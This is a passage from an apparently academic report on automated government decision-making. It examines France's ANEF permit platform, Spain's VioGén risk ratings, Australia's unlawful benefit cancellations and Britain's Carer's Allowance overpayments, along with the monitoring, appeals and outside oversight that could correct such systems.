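The Conseil d'État first ruled on the platform on 3 June 2022. It allowed the government to make an online procedure compulsory, but only if people who struggled with it received help and those who still could not use it had another way to apply. The government set up a fallback in August 2023. Applicants can use it only if a contact centre or a help desk at the prefecture confirms that the platform is at fault. The rules do not explain how staff should confirm this, and the rights defender found that staff generally did not do so.

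Ten associations then asked the interior minister to repair the platform. He replied in January 2025 that he had passed their request to his staff. The court later held that this letter decided nothing, so the associations could not challenge it. But the minister's continued silence became a deemed refusal on 21 February 2025, which they could challenge. The associations could therefore use a rule designed for individual applicants to challenge the whole system in court.

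In *Fédération des Acteurs de la Solidarité et autres* (5 May 2026), the Conseil d'État's Assembly, which is reserved for the most important disputes, held that whoever runs a public service must correct faults that abnormally restrict access or endanger people's legal rights. If the breach is serious or recurrent and the authority could reasonably do more, a court may order the authority to correct the faults, but the court may not choose public policy for the government.

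The minister had admitted that officials sometimes forgot to record the handover of a permit, and said he had repeatedly reminded them to do it. The court replied that these reminders only showed how persistent the problem was, and that applicants needed a way to report the mistake. It also objected that people could not change their address, add new evidence or apply for several kinds of permit at once. The last restriction matters because a refusal can lead to an order to leave France before anyone has considered whether the person qualifies on another ground.

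The most important part of the ruling concerned the certificate that proves a person's status while their permit is being renewed. The prefecture must issue it before the old permit expires and keep renewing it, without waiting to be asked. In many cases it did so late or not at all. The day before the hearing, the minister announced the equivalent of 500 more full-time staff, an increase of about 20%, and automatic renewal of the certificates for up to 12 months. The judges thought these measures might help considerably but could not yet tell how much.

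*Public services*, the Conseil d'État's English summary, lists the changes the state had to make within six months, including timely certificates, a way to correct errors and the option to make several applications. The court also required changes to social security rules, because some benefit offices had refused to accept the certificates as proof of legal residence.

The associations did not succeed on greyed-out options and premature closures. The court found too little evidence about these problems and considered that the fallback could deal with them. This part of the ruling is less convincing, because the rights defender had called the fallback a "phantom" that very few people could reach, and someone the system has wrongly shut out would struggle to document how many others it has shut out.

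In an April 2026 instruction, the Ministère de l'Intérieur (2026) had already asked prefects for trained staff to help the most vulnerable applicants. But after the ruling, a member of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French Parliament, wrote that constituents regularly reported being unable to complete procedures. La Cimade, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme and other groups are also parties to a second case about the platform, according to a brief published by the migrants' rights group Gisti (2026).

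The six months ended in November 2026. By then the government had also adopted a decree on foreign workers' permits that gives prefectures 90 days to answer, according to DemarchesAdministratives.fr's *Titre de séjour, travail des étrangers* (2026). If silence after that period counts as a refusal, the shorter deadline lets workers go to court a month earlier, but it does not make prefectures decide faster. Renewals took an average of 117 days in 2025, so many cases could pass the deadline unless the extra staff speed up processing considerably.

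### When a low risk score leads to inaction

Deadlines protect people who have asked for something, but a risk score can also cause an authority to overlook people who have made no formal application or do not know what the score has ruled out. If a program ranks care homes for inspection and puts one at the bottom, no inspector visits it. The authority does not notify the residents that it has decided not to protect them, and no four-month period begins.

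To challenge this inaction, they would have to show that the authority had a duty to inspect this particular home, which is difficult if the law lets it set priorities. The score makes this harder by giving the authority an apparently careful reason for doing nothing. Errors in the score may also go unnoticed, because inspectors who visit only high-scoring homes find problems there and the authority learns little about the homes it ignored. The authority can partly correct this by inspecting a random sample of low-scoring homes.

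### VioGén: police protection and risk ratings

Spanish police have used the VioGén system since 2007 to rate the risk that a woman who has reported abuse will suffer further violence. An officer fills in a questionnaire of about 35 indicators, including earlier violence, threats and the man's access to weapons, and the software assigns a risk level. For most of the system's history, the levels were "not appreciated" (no appreciable risk), low, medium, high and extreme. Each level brought protective measures, from advice and a contact number at the lowest to constant police protection at the highest.

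Officers could raise the rating but not lower it, which is sensible where a missed danger may lead to a death. But they left about 95% of the ratings unchanged, so the questionnaire usually determined how much protection a woman received.

In 2022 the Eticas Foundation, a Spanish group that audits algorithms, published an external audit of the system. The interior ministry had not given it access, so it relied on public data, documents and interviews, including with 31 women who had been through the procedure. Eticas estimated that in 2021 only about one in seven women who asked the police for protection received it. Many of the women interviewed described problems with the questionnaire, which they had often answered soon after an assault and without a lawyer. A frightened woman who leaves out a threat may unknowingly lower her own rating.

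The *New York Times* reported in 2024 on a judicial review of 98 killings, in which VioGén had rated 55 of the women at low or negligible risk. Most women receive such a rating. If six in seven do, and the two sets of figures are comparable, a woman with a higher rating was nearly five times as likely to be killed as one with a lower rating. The real difference in danger may be larger, since police protection presumably prevented some deaths in the higher group. The software can therefore be useful for deciding whom to protect first, but a low or negligible rating is a poor reason to give a woman almost no protection, because more than half of the women killed had one.

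In September 2020 Spain's National Court held the state liable in one such case. A woman had reported her husband in 2016 and asked for protection. Civil Guard officers recorded no appreciable risk, a judge refused a protection order, and the husband killed her within weeks. The court found that the police had not given her the protection her situation required, and it awarded €180,000 to her children and parents. Completing the questionnaire correctly did not fulfil the officers' duty to protect her.

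The ruling gives police forces a reason to consider more than the score, but it also shows the limits of compensation. The family had to wait four years, and a woman who survives after being rated too low may never be able to prove how the rating harmed her.

In 2019 the ministry added a second calculation to assess the risk of murder. A new version, VioGén 2, abolished the "not appreciated" level in January 2025, so every woman now starts at low risk or above. This removes a label that made it easier for officers to do nothing. How much the change helps women depends on whether a "low" rating now brings more protection than "not appreciated" did.

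### Would deemed approval suit automated procedures?

Deemed approval is appealing when software causes an authority's silence, because it makes the authority bear the risk. It could work automatically, since a program can count days and issue a permit when the deadline passes. But it would not have helped anyone whom ANEF blocked from filing an application, because the count would never have started.

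Deemed approval also works badly for benefits. If a housing allowance is deemed approved, the amount still has to be decided. The applications still undecided at the deadline may also be the ones a program has flagged as doubtful, so the agency would have to pay the claims it had reason to check.

An authority might also use its automated system to avoid deemed approval, the rule that an application counts as approved if the authority misses the deadline. It could program the system to refuse every undecided application the evening before the deadline, or to request another document and so restart the time limit. A law on deemed approval would therefore have to provide that an automatic refusal or closure does not count unless an official has considered the case.

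Treating silence as approval is more promising for renewals. Suppose 10,000 permit renewals pass their deadline and 9,600 of the applicants still meet the conditions. Treating silence as refusal wrongly leaves 9,600 people without status, while treating it as approval wrongly extends 400 permits until an official withdraws them. Refusal would do less harm only if each mistaken extension were more than 24 times as harmful as each mistaken refusal. That might be true of a licence to handle explosives, but it is very unlikely to be true of a cleaner's residence permit.

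A milder remedy is to keep an existing right in force until the authority decides. The French extension certificate is meant to do this, and making its renewal automatic would protect most people without committing the state to a final answer. A bill in the Assemblée nationale proposes automatic renewal of residence permits. Ten-year residence cards are already renewable as of right, so the authority has even less to examine in those cases. Temporary continuation is probably the best response to an authority's silence for people who already hold a right, but it does not help first-time applicants, who still need a court order or a substitute official.

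### Whether AI has shortened waiting times

There is much better evidence that AI saves time on particular tasks than that it shortens waits. The British asylum pilots, for example, timed caseworkers' tasks rather than the wait from application to decision.

When an office has a large backlog, saving time on each case can take months to shorten the wait noticeably. If an office receives and decides 1,000 cases a month and has 12,000 waiting, a new applicant waits about a year. With a tool that reduces the work on each case by 10%, the same staff can decide about 1,111 cases a month. The backlog then falls by 111 a month, and after a year the wait is a little under ten months. Clearing the backlog would take about nine years, assuming that applications do not increase and managers do not use the saving to cut staff.

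The French experience is a warning against expecting technology alone to reduce delays. ANEF, an online filing service, was designed to speed up the issuing of permits, but the average time for a renewal rose by 92% between 2018 and 2025. Growth in applications explains part of the delay, and ANEF is not an AI system.

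## Monitoring the system and stopping it when it is wrong

A fault in an automated system goes on harming people until someone with the power to stop it notices. An authority has to test the software before launch and after every change, check a sample of its live decisions, keep records, and decide in advance who may halt it. Australia's employment department (DEWR) ran many checks on its benefit cancellations, but none compared the software with the current law. In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had a system that did flag possible overpayments of Carer's Allowance, but for years staff examined only about half of the alerts.

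### Testing against the statute

In a guide, the Commonwealth Ombudsman tells agencies to base their tests on the legislation, test again whenever they modify the system, and monitor its decisions for as long as it runs. In practice, someone who knows the statute can invent test cases and write down the correct answer to each, and the agency can then run the cases through the software.

The official explanation of Australia's 2022 amendment contains a good test case, in which a job seeker misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day. Under the amended law, an official has to consider whether cancelling the payment is appropriate. The software fails the test if it cancels the payment as soon as the tester records that the job seeker missed the appointment without a reasonable excuse.

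Agencies usually run such tests before releasing a new version of the software, so they can miss a change in the law if the software is not updated. DEWR tested its system before each release but did not update it to reflect the 2022 amendment. Its tests also compared the software with the department's business rules, and the ombudsman found no assurance that they compared it with the law. New statutes, court rulings and legal advice should therefore prompt tests even when the code has not changed.

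Repairs can also cause faults. In February 2024 DEWR discovered that its fixes for two earlier errors had caused another, which wrongly imposed 99 penalties on 73 job seekers. An agency may catch such faults before launch if it runs all its test cases after each repair, including those for parts of the system it did not mean to change.

### Checking a random sample

Test cases cover only the situations that someone thought of, so officials also need to check real decisions. German tax offices can settle returns automatically and use a risk management system to pick out those that need an official's attention. Section 88(5) of the *Fiscal Code of Germany*, which the German Federal Ministry of Finance publishes in English, requires them also to select a sufficient number of cases at random for an official to examine. Without these cases, they would learn little about the returns that the system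 let through. The section also requires that officials be able to choose cases themselves and that the tax authorities regularly review whether the risk system is achieving its purpose.

The statute does not specify how many cases are sufficient, but a short calculation gives a starting point. Suppose 1% of a system's decisions are wrong and checkers always recognise a mistake. The chance that 300 random checks all land on correct decisions is 0.99 to the power 300, or about 5%, so the checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one error. At 20 minutes each, the 300 checks take 100 hours.

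Finding rarer errors takes much larger samples. If 0.1% of decisions are wrong, checking 300 gives only a 26% chance of finding an error, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000 checks. Finding an error is also easier than measuring how common errors are. Three mistakes in 300 checks give an estimated error rate of 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%. For an agency that makes a million decisions a year, that range is 2,000 to 29,000 wrong decisions.

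A general sample can miss a rare but severe kind of decision. ACOSS (2025), the Australian welfare organisations' council, put payment suspensions under the Targeted Compliance Framework at a million in a year. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports 985 unlawful cancellations in 27 months. If suspensions ran at the same rate throughout, a random sample of 300 suspensions and cancellations would have had about a one-in-eight chance of including any of those unlawful cancellations. Agencies therefore need a separate sample for each kind of decision that can take away someone's income.

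Sampling fails if the checkers apply the same outdated rule as the software. If *p* is the error rate and *d* is the chance that a checker recognises an error, the probability that *n* checks find at least one error is 1 − (1 − *pd*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1% and checkers who recognise 60% of errors, 300 checks have an 84% chance of finding at least one. But if the checkers' manual contains the outdated rule, *d* is zero, and so is the probability of finding an error, regardless of the number of checks.

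All 985 Australian cancellations were unlawful, so a checker could have found the fault by comparing any one of them with the amended statute. An agency can guard against a shared mistake by having a lawyer check a few cases from each sample against the legislation rather than the manual.

### Records, complaints and reversals

Once an agency finds a fault, it needs records of past decisions to work out who else the fault affected. The EU's AI Act requires authorities to keep the logs they control from a high-risk system for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. An authority that kept logs for only six months could lose most of the evidence if a fault lasted as long as the one in Australia, where the cancellations had been unlawful for about 17 months before anyone raised the problem.

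Reversed decisions can give an earlier warning. Under the Australian framework, private employment companies set many of the job seekers' tasks and record whether they complete them. The ombudsman found that officials overturned a high proportion of the companies' decisions. For example, when Services Australia interviewed job seekers close to the Penalty Zone, it found that many could not meet the requirements in their job plans. DEWR's action against the companies did not appear to match the number of reversals. The ombudsman recommended that DEWR use the reversal figures to find poor decision-making and tell the companies which of their decisions had been overturned.

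An agency can detect some problems only by comparing groups. First Nations people made up about 16% of those using the employment service but 46% of those who lost payments unlawfully. A regular breakdown of cancellations by group could have revealed this disparity before the lawyers raised the legal problem. It would have given someone a reason to read the files, though it would not have identified the cause.

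Such comparisons may require sensitive data, which European authorities can process only in limited circumstances. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, extends an exception to authorities that use AI systems, allowing them to process this data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It gives the example of risk-scoring tools for public permits and licences.

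### Who may stop the system, and on what sign

Article 26 also requires an authority to monitor a high-risk system and suspend it if the authority has reason to think the system may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The authority must inform the system's provider and the market regulator without undue delay. Article 26 does not require certainty, so an authority with a credible warning should not wait for a final legal opinion. However, these duties will not apply to most benefit and immigration systems until December 2027. The European Union attributed the delay to late technical standards and unfinished arrangements for national supervision.

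The article leaves the authority to decide who can order the suspension. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart does not provide control. An organisation should be able to name the reviewer and show what powers that person has, what event requires intervention, and how to escalate a problem.

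A numerical threshold can make the decision to intervene depend less on one manager's willingness to act. Suppose an agency tolerates an error rate of 0.5% and checks 300 decisions a month. It expects one or two errors and agrees to halt the system if it finds five or more. If the true error rate were 0.5%, this would happen by chance in about 2% of months, or about once every four and a half years. If the rate rose to 3%, the agency would have about a 95% chance of reaching the threshold in the first month. A lower threshold would catch smaller increases in the error rate but would also halt the system more often when the rate was still tolerable.

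An agency should not wait for such a count before acting on a legal fault. If a lawyer shows that the software skips a step the statute requires, every decision that needed that step is suspect.

The person who orders a halt must also decide how much to stop. An agency can often keep paying people while it holds back proposed cancellations for an official to consider. It should also decide what must happen before the software restarts. In DEWR's *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report* (2025), the department's secretary undertook not to resume reductions or cancellations until the process had been clearly shown to comply with the law.

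### The Australian cancellations: how every check missed the fault

In the Penalty Zone, a job seeker who has no reasonable excuse for failing to complete a task loses one week's payment the first time and two weeks' payment the second time. After a third failure, the payment stops for four weeks and the person has to apply again. The software kept imposing this last penalty automatically after the 2022 amendment.

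The mistake began while DEWR was preparing the bill in 2021. Its policy staff assumed that its lawyers understood the automated process, while the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood the amendment. DEWR later told the ombudsman that the new wording was never designed to support automated decisions. Either team could have discovered the conflict by asking the other to describe a cancellation from start to finish.

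Services Australia, which would have to apply the law, came closer to finding the problem. In April 2021 it asked DEWR to explain the removal of "must" and said a meeting to discuss its questions was "critically important". After the meeting, DEWR wrote that the bill was meant to support existing processes and that it understood Services Australia had identified no effects on its work. The ombudsman saw no record of further concerns. He acknowledged that the amendment was a small part of a large bill and that the agencies had little time, but thought Services Australia should have pressed harder.

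After the law took effect on 8 April 2022, neither agency's quality checks were likely to reveal the fault. DEWR reviewed demerit points, trained staff and examined how employment companies recorded missed appointments. These checks mainly concerned the content of individual decisions. Services Australia had a system for checking whether legislation supported decisions and a team that investigated serious harm to customers. But it believed the automatic cancellations were lawful, so its checkers had no reason to mark them as errors. DEWR could also ask Services Australia for case studies of how it applied penalties, but these would probably have reflected the same belief.

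DEWR already had reason to distrust the software. In April 2020 its IT staff had found a 2018 error that kept people in the Penalty Zone too long, and the following year they found a similar one. The two errors affected an estimated 1,165 people, and DEWR did not release fixes until August and September 2023. Nobody discovered another 2018 error until May 2024. It had put 88 people in the Penalty Zone before anyone had finished assessing whether they could meet their requirements.

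In June 2025 the consultancy Deloitte completed a review of the whole system. Deloitte found that the software had become increasingly unstable and did not match the policy or the legislation. It could not give any assurance that the resulting decisions were sound.

DEWR had drafted the missing protections framework and consulted on it in 2022 and 2023, then put it aside. A parliamentary committee called for it in November 2023. The department told the ombudsman that many of the protections already existed in practice, but he thought developing them properly could have reduced the risk of unlawful cancellations. That would have depended on which checks the framework required, because the system would have passed further tests against the business rules.

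### Ten months from warning to pause

After the outside lawyers warned DEWR in September 2023, the department took almost six weeks to request formal advice. The final advice did not arrive until September 2024, two months after the department had stopped the cancellations. Since the department stopped them without the final advice, it could have done so when the draft arrived in March.

At the average rate of about 36 a month, officials and software cancelled roughly 360 payments in the ten months between the warning and the pause. By December 2025, DEWR had paid 604 people compensation averaging about A$1,445. At that amount per case, continuing all the cancelled payments would have cost about A$520,000. Some of that money would have gone to people whose payments an official could lawfully have stopped, but the total was a small sum for a national benefits system to risk while it checked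 the law.

The halt was also incomplete. After the decision to pause, the system still wrongly cancelled 45 people's payments under a separate rule for job seekers who do not get back in touch. DEWR paused cancellations under that rule on 24 September 2024. An agency needs to confirm that a stop order has taken effect, for example by checking each day whether the system has made any of the decisions covered by the order.

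DEWR did not announce the July pause publicly, and it did not brief the ombudsman's office until 27 November, though the ombudsman thought it should have done so in July. In March 2025 it paused several other penalties, including one- and two-week payment reductions. Temporary suspensions continued, so job seekers could still have their payments held up.

### Carer's Allowance: alerts that nobody examined

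Carer's Allowance goes to people in Britain who spend at least 35 hours a week caring for a disabled person. In 2025–26 it paid £83.30 a week, and carers could earn up to £196 a week after certain deductions. Anyone who earns a penny more loses the whole payment for that week. A carer who exceeds the limit by £1 every week and keeps being paid owes about £333 after four weeks and more than £8,600 after two years. The size of the debt depends largely on how quickly the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) acts on the first sign of excess earnings.

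The government asked Liz Sayce, a disability policy expert, to find out why so many carers had built up such debts. Her *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* (Sayce, 2025) describes how officials had long collected warnings without the staff to examine them. Between 2016 and 2018, data matching identified an average of 3,220 cases a month that deserved investigation, but managers asked the team to investigate only 380.

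In autumn 2018 DWP introduced the Verify Earnings and Pensions Service, which receives payroll data from the tax authority three times a day and alerts staff when a carer seems to have earned too much. DWP told a parliamentary committee in 2019 that the service would help to prevent overpayments. But the business case, which the Treasury had approved, provided only enough staff to process half the alerts, because that would be enough to achieve the planned savings. From 2020–21 to 2023–24, staff processed about half of them.

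An algorithm determined which alerts they saw first. It used the type of alert and how often the carer was paid, but not how long the carer might have been over the limit. Unprocessed alerts expired after 187 days, but if another arrived for the same carer, the system added it to the existing alert and restarted the 187 days. A carer who earned too much every month could therefore remain in the queue while the debt grew. Sayce heard of one alert that had been in the queue for more than five years.

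In 2022–23 staff investigated 50,000 cases and found or prevented an overpayment in 12,600, about a quarter. In 2024–25 they processed 76% of alerts, and about a quarter of those still revealed an overpayment. If the algorithm had been good at ranking the most productive alerts first, a smaller proportion of the additional alerts should have revealed overpayments. The alerts that staff ignored in 2022–23 may therefore have pointed to roughly another 12,000 overpayments, although more than one alert could concern the same carer.

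Between 2019 and 2024, DWP detected an earnings-related overpayment for one in five carers who combined the allowance with paid work. By February 2025, about 86,900 people owed money for this reason. DWP had missed the scale of the problem partly because it compared overpayments with the total number of claimants, most of whom had no job. Until Sayce's review, nobody had calculated the rate among those who worked.

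DWP was also applying a faulty rule, which more staff would not have corrected. The regulations let officials average earnings that vary from week to week, so a carer could earn £220 one week and £160 the next and still be within a £196 limit. DWP's guidance allowed this so rarely that staff told Sayce it almost never happened. DWP created false debts by refusing to average when the law allowed it, the opposite of the error in Robodebt, where officials averaged income unlawfully. Processing every alert promptly would have kept debts smaller, but it would also have applied the wrong rule to more people.

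### The British government's response

The UK government accepted all or part of 38 of Sayce's 40 recommendations. It admitted in its *Government Response to the Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* (2025) that its guidance on averaging had been wrong since 2015, and said it had corrected the version its officials use. It had also funded extra staff for 2025–26 to clear the old alerts and examine all new ones. Sayce was pleased that DWP had tackled the backlog, according to the government's *Government to accept key recommendations of Sayce review on Carer's Allowance*.

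The government's response does less to keep the backlog from returning. Sayce asked for a time limit for handling alerts, but the government promised only to act as close as possible to the date an alert arrives. The extra staffing it announced was for one year. Reducing the payment gradually as earnings rise would make a missed alert far less costly, but a system that does this is probably several years away.

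DWP began to reassess past decisions in April 2026. UK Parliament's *Progress on responding to the recommendations from the Independent Review into overpayments* (2026), a ministerial statement, forecasts more than 200,000 reviews, with about 25,000 carers having their debts reduced or receiving refunds. DWP may no longer hold the information it needs for some older cases, because data protection law limits how long it can keep personal data. It planned to provide an online form for carers in these cases in late 2026. UK Parliament's *Carer's Allowance* (2026) records that in October the minister Stephen Timms told others still waiting that they did not need to do anything.

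### The cost of stopping

Stopping an entire benefits system can harm the people it is supposed to protect. Citizens Advice's *If you've been affected by the DWP cyber attack* concerns an involuntary shutdown, but it gives some idea of the harm. It offers help with missing payments, backdated claims and avoiding sanctions while online services are down. An agency that finds a fault in the part of its system that stops benefits should therefore keep the part that pays them running.

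If the agency hands the halted decisions to officials, the staffing cost depends mainly on how many there are. One official who spent half a day on each case could have handled Australia's 36 or so cancellations a month. A million suspensions a year, at 20 minutes each, would take about 333,000 hours, or the work of some 200 full-time officials. The Australian government has set aside A$44 million to repair the compliance system, largely for staff who will consider people's circumstances before reductions and cancellations resume, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026).

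Stopping a fraud check has a different cost, because the agency may pay fraudulent claims. Suppose a program holds back 1,000 claims a month, each worth £400, and 300 of them are fraudulent. Switching it off for a month would lose up to £120,000, while leaving it on would keep £280,000 from 700 people who are entitled to it. Even if those people are paid eventually, the delay can make them miss rent. If 900 of the claims were fraudulent, there would be a much stronger case for keeping the program on and having officials check the held claims quickly. The agency needs a recent random sample of held claims to estimate how many are fraudulent.

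These costs also fall on different people. The cost of halting a fraud check or employing a larger team appears in the agency's accounts within months, whereas the cost of an unlawful cancellation or a growing overpayment falls first on the claimant. DWP's business case for Carer's Allowance counted the money the department would save or recover but did not seem to consider how carers would benefit from an early warning, so not acting on half the alerts looked efficient.

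## Appeals, courts and outside oversight bodies

If an agency misses a fault in its own system, or finds one and doesn't fix it, someone else has to get it corrected. The person affected can appeal, and an ombudsman, auditor or regulator can investigate. Appeals can work well against a single wrong decision, but much less well against a wrong rule that software has applied to thousands of people, most of whom never complain.

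### Internal review, tribunals and courts

An appeal usually starts inside the agency. In Australia, another official, normally more senior, reconsiders the case in an internal review. The person can then often apply to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal in October 2024. The tribunal takes the place of the original decision-maker and looks for the "correct or preferable" decision, according to the Attorney-General's Department's consultation paper *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024). In judicial review, a court normally sends an unlawful decision back for the agency to make again.

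Suppose a program stops a student's housing allowance because it counts her student loan as income, although the statute excludes loans. An internal reviewer may repeat the mistake, since the agency's manual probably contains the same rule as the software. A tribunal can apply the statute and restore her allowance. A court can declare that student loans do not count as income, which helps everyone in her position, but she may need a lawyer and have to wait a year or more for a ruling.

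A claimant needs a decision to appeal against. Australian courts generally review decisions that are "final or operative and determinative", which usually excludes intermediate steps. If a risk score leads an official to refuse a claim, the claimant can challenge the refusal but often not the score.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Australian tax office sent a man a computer-generated letter that appeared to accept a lump sum to settle his debt, including interest. He paid, and the office later demanded more interest. A majority of the Federal Court held that the letter was not a decision, and so did not bind the office, because no official had made up their mind to waive the interest. A statute can prevent this by treating a computer's output as an official's decision, as Australia's main social security statute does.

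### Few people appeal

There was roughly one tribunal case about Robodebt's averaging for every 900 people the government later refunded. Some of the others had disputed their debts within the department, so the share who objected was higher than this ratio suggests.

Many people do not know that they can appeal or what the deadline is. In June 2026, lawyers in New South Wales proposed that notices about automated decisions should state whether the decision can be reviewed, the time limit and what to do next, according to their professional journal, LSJ. This would cost agencies little, but it would not help people who are too ill to appeal or who assume that the computer must be right.

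Language models may be increasing the number of appeals and complaints. Boughey (2026), in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that they have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaint bodies. A claimant who could not have written an appeal letter can now produce one in minutes, which helps people without lawyers. But if a tribunal that decides 1,000 cases a month starts to receive 1,500, it will have 6,000 extra cases waiting after a year, or six months' work.

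Even if many people appealed, their appeals would come late. The Attorney-General's Department acknowledges that Robodebt did considerable harm before reviews and court cases could stop it. The Department therefore distinguishes safeguards that depend on a complaint from those, such as audits, that an agency must apply whether or not anyone complains.

### A win that corrects one case

Suppose the rule about student loans wrongly costs 20,000 people £600 each. If one in 200 appeals and 80 of those 100 people win, the agency repays £48,000 and keeps almost £12 million. Accepting each defeat is much cheaper than going to a higher court and losing there, because that ruling would apply to everyone affected. Robodebt's managers had the same incentive when they obeyed tribunal orders in individual cases and kept averaging income in the rest.

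Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that people will accept automated power more readily if they can get an impartial second look, with "remedies that fix both outcomes and rules". One way to provide such remedies is a duty to apply or appeal, under which an agency that loses on a point affecting other cases would have a fixed period to change its rule or ask a higher tribunal to decide.

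The US Social Security Administration has a version of this duty. In the early 1980s, when disability claimants won in federal appeal courts, it paid them but refused to follow the rulings in other people's cases, a practice called "nonacquiescence". After lawsuits and pressure from Congress, it adopted rules in 1990. When an appeal-court ruling conflicts with its policy, it now publishes an explanation of how it will apply the ruling within that court's region, unless it seeks further review. People whose claims it refused between the ruling and that publication can ask it to apply the ruling to them.

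A duty of this kind is harder to attach to first-tier tribunals, where two members may decide the same point differently in the same week. An agency should not have to rewrite its software after every decision. But it could be required to appeal, so that a higher tier settles the point, and to publish its reasons if it neither appeals nor changes the software. The Royal Commission recommended publishing first-tier decisions and having departments identify significant ones. Both steps would help lawyers notice that an agency keeps losing on the same ground.

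Organisations can use a group claim to challenge a rule directly. In the Netherlands, civil rights organisations sued over SyRI, a system that combined data from many public bodies to pick out possible benefit fraud in selected neighbourhoods. The District Court of The Hague ruled on 5 February 2020 that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life, because the system was not transparent or verifiable enough. The government did not appeal. The organisations did not have to find a resident whom SyRI had wrongly accused, which would have been difficult because residents generally did not know the system had examined them.

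Such claims need an organisation with money and persistence, and a court can usually consider only the points the organisation raises. They are still better suited to a faulty program than hundreds of separate appeals, because the judge examines the rule once and the ruling covers everyone.

### Reviews that return to the same system

Sometimes an appeal cannot even correct the applicant's own case. For Australian aged care funding and the planned disability budgets, a reviewer can only have the person assessed again with the same tool. Chaney (2026), in *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions*, the policy paper behind a bill on automated decisions, adds that for disability budgets even the Administrative Review Tribunal could only order another assessment.

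A second assessment may be enough for someone whose answers were wrong. If an assessor recorded that a man can wash himself when he cannot, for example, reassessing him should produce a better budget. But if every answer was right and the formula gives too little weight to his condition, the second result will match the first, after a review that may have taken 90 days. The process is still called merits review, but the tribunal can no longer reach the preferable decision.

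The obvious remedy is to let an official replace the automated decision. In its paper, the Attorney-General's Department considered allowing this when the decision was wrong in law, when another lawful outcome would be preferable, or only when the new outcome favoured the person. Limiting the power to errors of law suits a rule with one right answer, such as an age limit, but it would do little for someone whose condition the formula undervalues, because the tool would have applied the formula correctly.

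Most existing Australian provisions that let officials replace a decision do not oblige them to do so after finding an error, and many do not say when the replacement takes effect. If a program underpays someone by A$50 a week and an official corrects it after 20 weeks, a replacement that takes effect only from the correction costs the person A$1,000. The department suggested requiring officials to at least consider replacing the decision. It also raised the problem of people who have relied on a mistake in their favour. Some Australian laws already waive these people's debts in cases of hardship.

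### What a reviewer needs to see

A reviewer with the power to replace a result still has to find out what went wrong. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) propose a standard called reviewability. They take it from English administrative law, which treats a decision as a process that starts before the decision itself and continues into its effects. An organisation should therefore keep suitable records at every stage, including when it commissions the system, chooses the training data, tests the system, uses it in individual cases and investigates the consequences.

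The records have to cover what people did as well as what the software did. In the student's case, they might include:

- the order to the software company, which asked it to count "all regular payments";
- the test results, and who approved them;
- the version of the rule in force on the day, the data about her and the output;
- whether an official opened her file, and what that official changed;
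- later complaints about the same rule.

A tribunal could see from these that the mistake began with the order and affects every student with a loan. If she were given only an explanation of the output, she would learn only that her income was too high. Cobbe and colleagues object to relying on such explanations, partly because problems often originate outside the model and because the explanations leave the affected person to understand and challenge a technical system.

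They do not want organisations to record everything. Logs can expose private information, and a huge disclosure can hide the important page as effectively as disclosing nothing. Incomplete records can also lead readers to the wrong cause. What to record depends on who will use it. A judge may need the legal reasoning behind a rule, while an auditor needs results for thousands of cases.

Reviewability allows errors to be corrected but does not ensure that they are, and a small council may not be able to afford logging systems. The cost is easiest to justify for decisions that can take away a person's income or home. A British private member's bill, UK Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]*, would have made logging compulsory, barred authorities from buying systems that nobody can scrutinise, and created an independent dispute service. It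 did not become law in the 2024–26 session.

### Ombudsmen, auditors and data protection authorities

An ombudsman can start an own-motion investigation from a few complaints or a newspaper report, and can examine the whole system. Ombudsmen generally make recommendations rather than orders, so their influence depends on good information and on an agency's willingness to act.

Australia has improved the first of these. After officials misled the ombudsman about Robodebt, Parliament passed the *Oversight Legislation Amendment (Robodebt Royal Commission Response and Other Measures) Bill 2024*, which became law in February 2025. Agency heads and their staff now have an express legal duty to assist the ombudsman, which an official would breach by withholding legal advice. He also has wider access to agency records, including remote access. The new powers cover investigations that had already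 begun, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 22, 2024-25*. But the health department was still free merely to "note" his 2026 recommendation on overriding the aged care tool.

Audit offices report to parliament, choose many of their own subjects and can usually inspect an agency's systems. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit tested nine algorithms that Dutch public bodies used. Three met all its basic requirements. The other six had faults ranging from poor control over the algorithm's performance to bias and weak security. The police, for example, had not checked for bias in a system that predicts where crimes will occur. The audit shows that an inspection can find a range of faults in systems already in use, but the auditors selected the nine algorithms themselves, so the proportion with faults may not hold for all Dutch government algorithms.

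Data protection authorities have stronger powers. Under the GDPR they can demand access, order an organisation to stop processing data, and in many countries fine public bodies, as the Dutch authority did in the childcare benefits case. But their remit is narrower because it covers only the handling of personal data, and a program can handle data lawfully and still misapply a benefit rule.

They also write guidance. The Dutch authority published draft guidance on explaining automated decisions on 21 April 2026, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. In Britain, regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the Information Commissioner's Office to prepare a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making* (2026).

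### Public registers and impact assessments

These bodies cannot easily inspect a system they don't know exists. A public register addresses this by listing the systems an authority uses, what they do and who is responsible for them. It could also help the student's lawyer discover that a program rather than an official had read her income.

Registers are often badly incomplete. The Netherlands opened a national algorithm register in December 2022. In October 2024 the Court of Audit reported that 70 central government organisations had told it about 433 AI systems. Only 5% of these were in the register, so someone relying on it would have known of only about 22. Some of the 433 were experiments or tools for internal work, which may not have belonged in the register, so the 5% figure does not measure compliance. The Court also found that the organisations had not assessed the risks of more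 than half of the systems.

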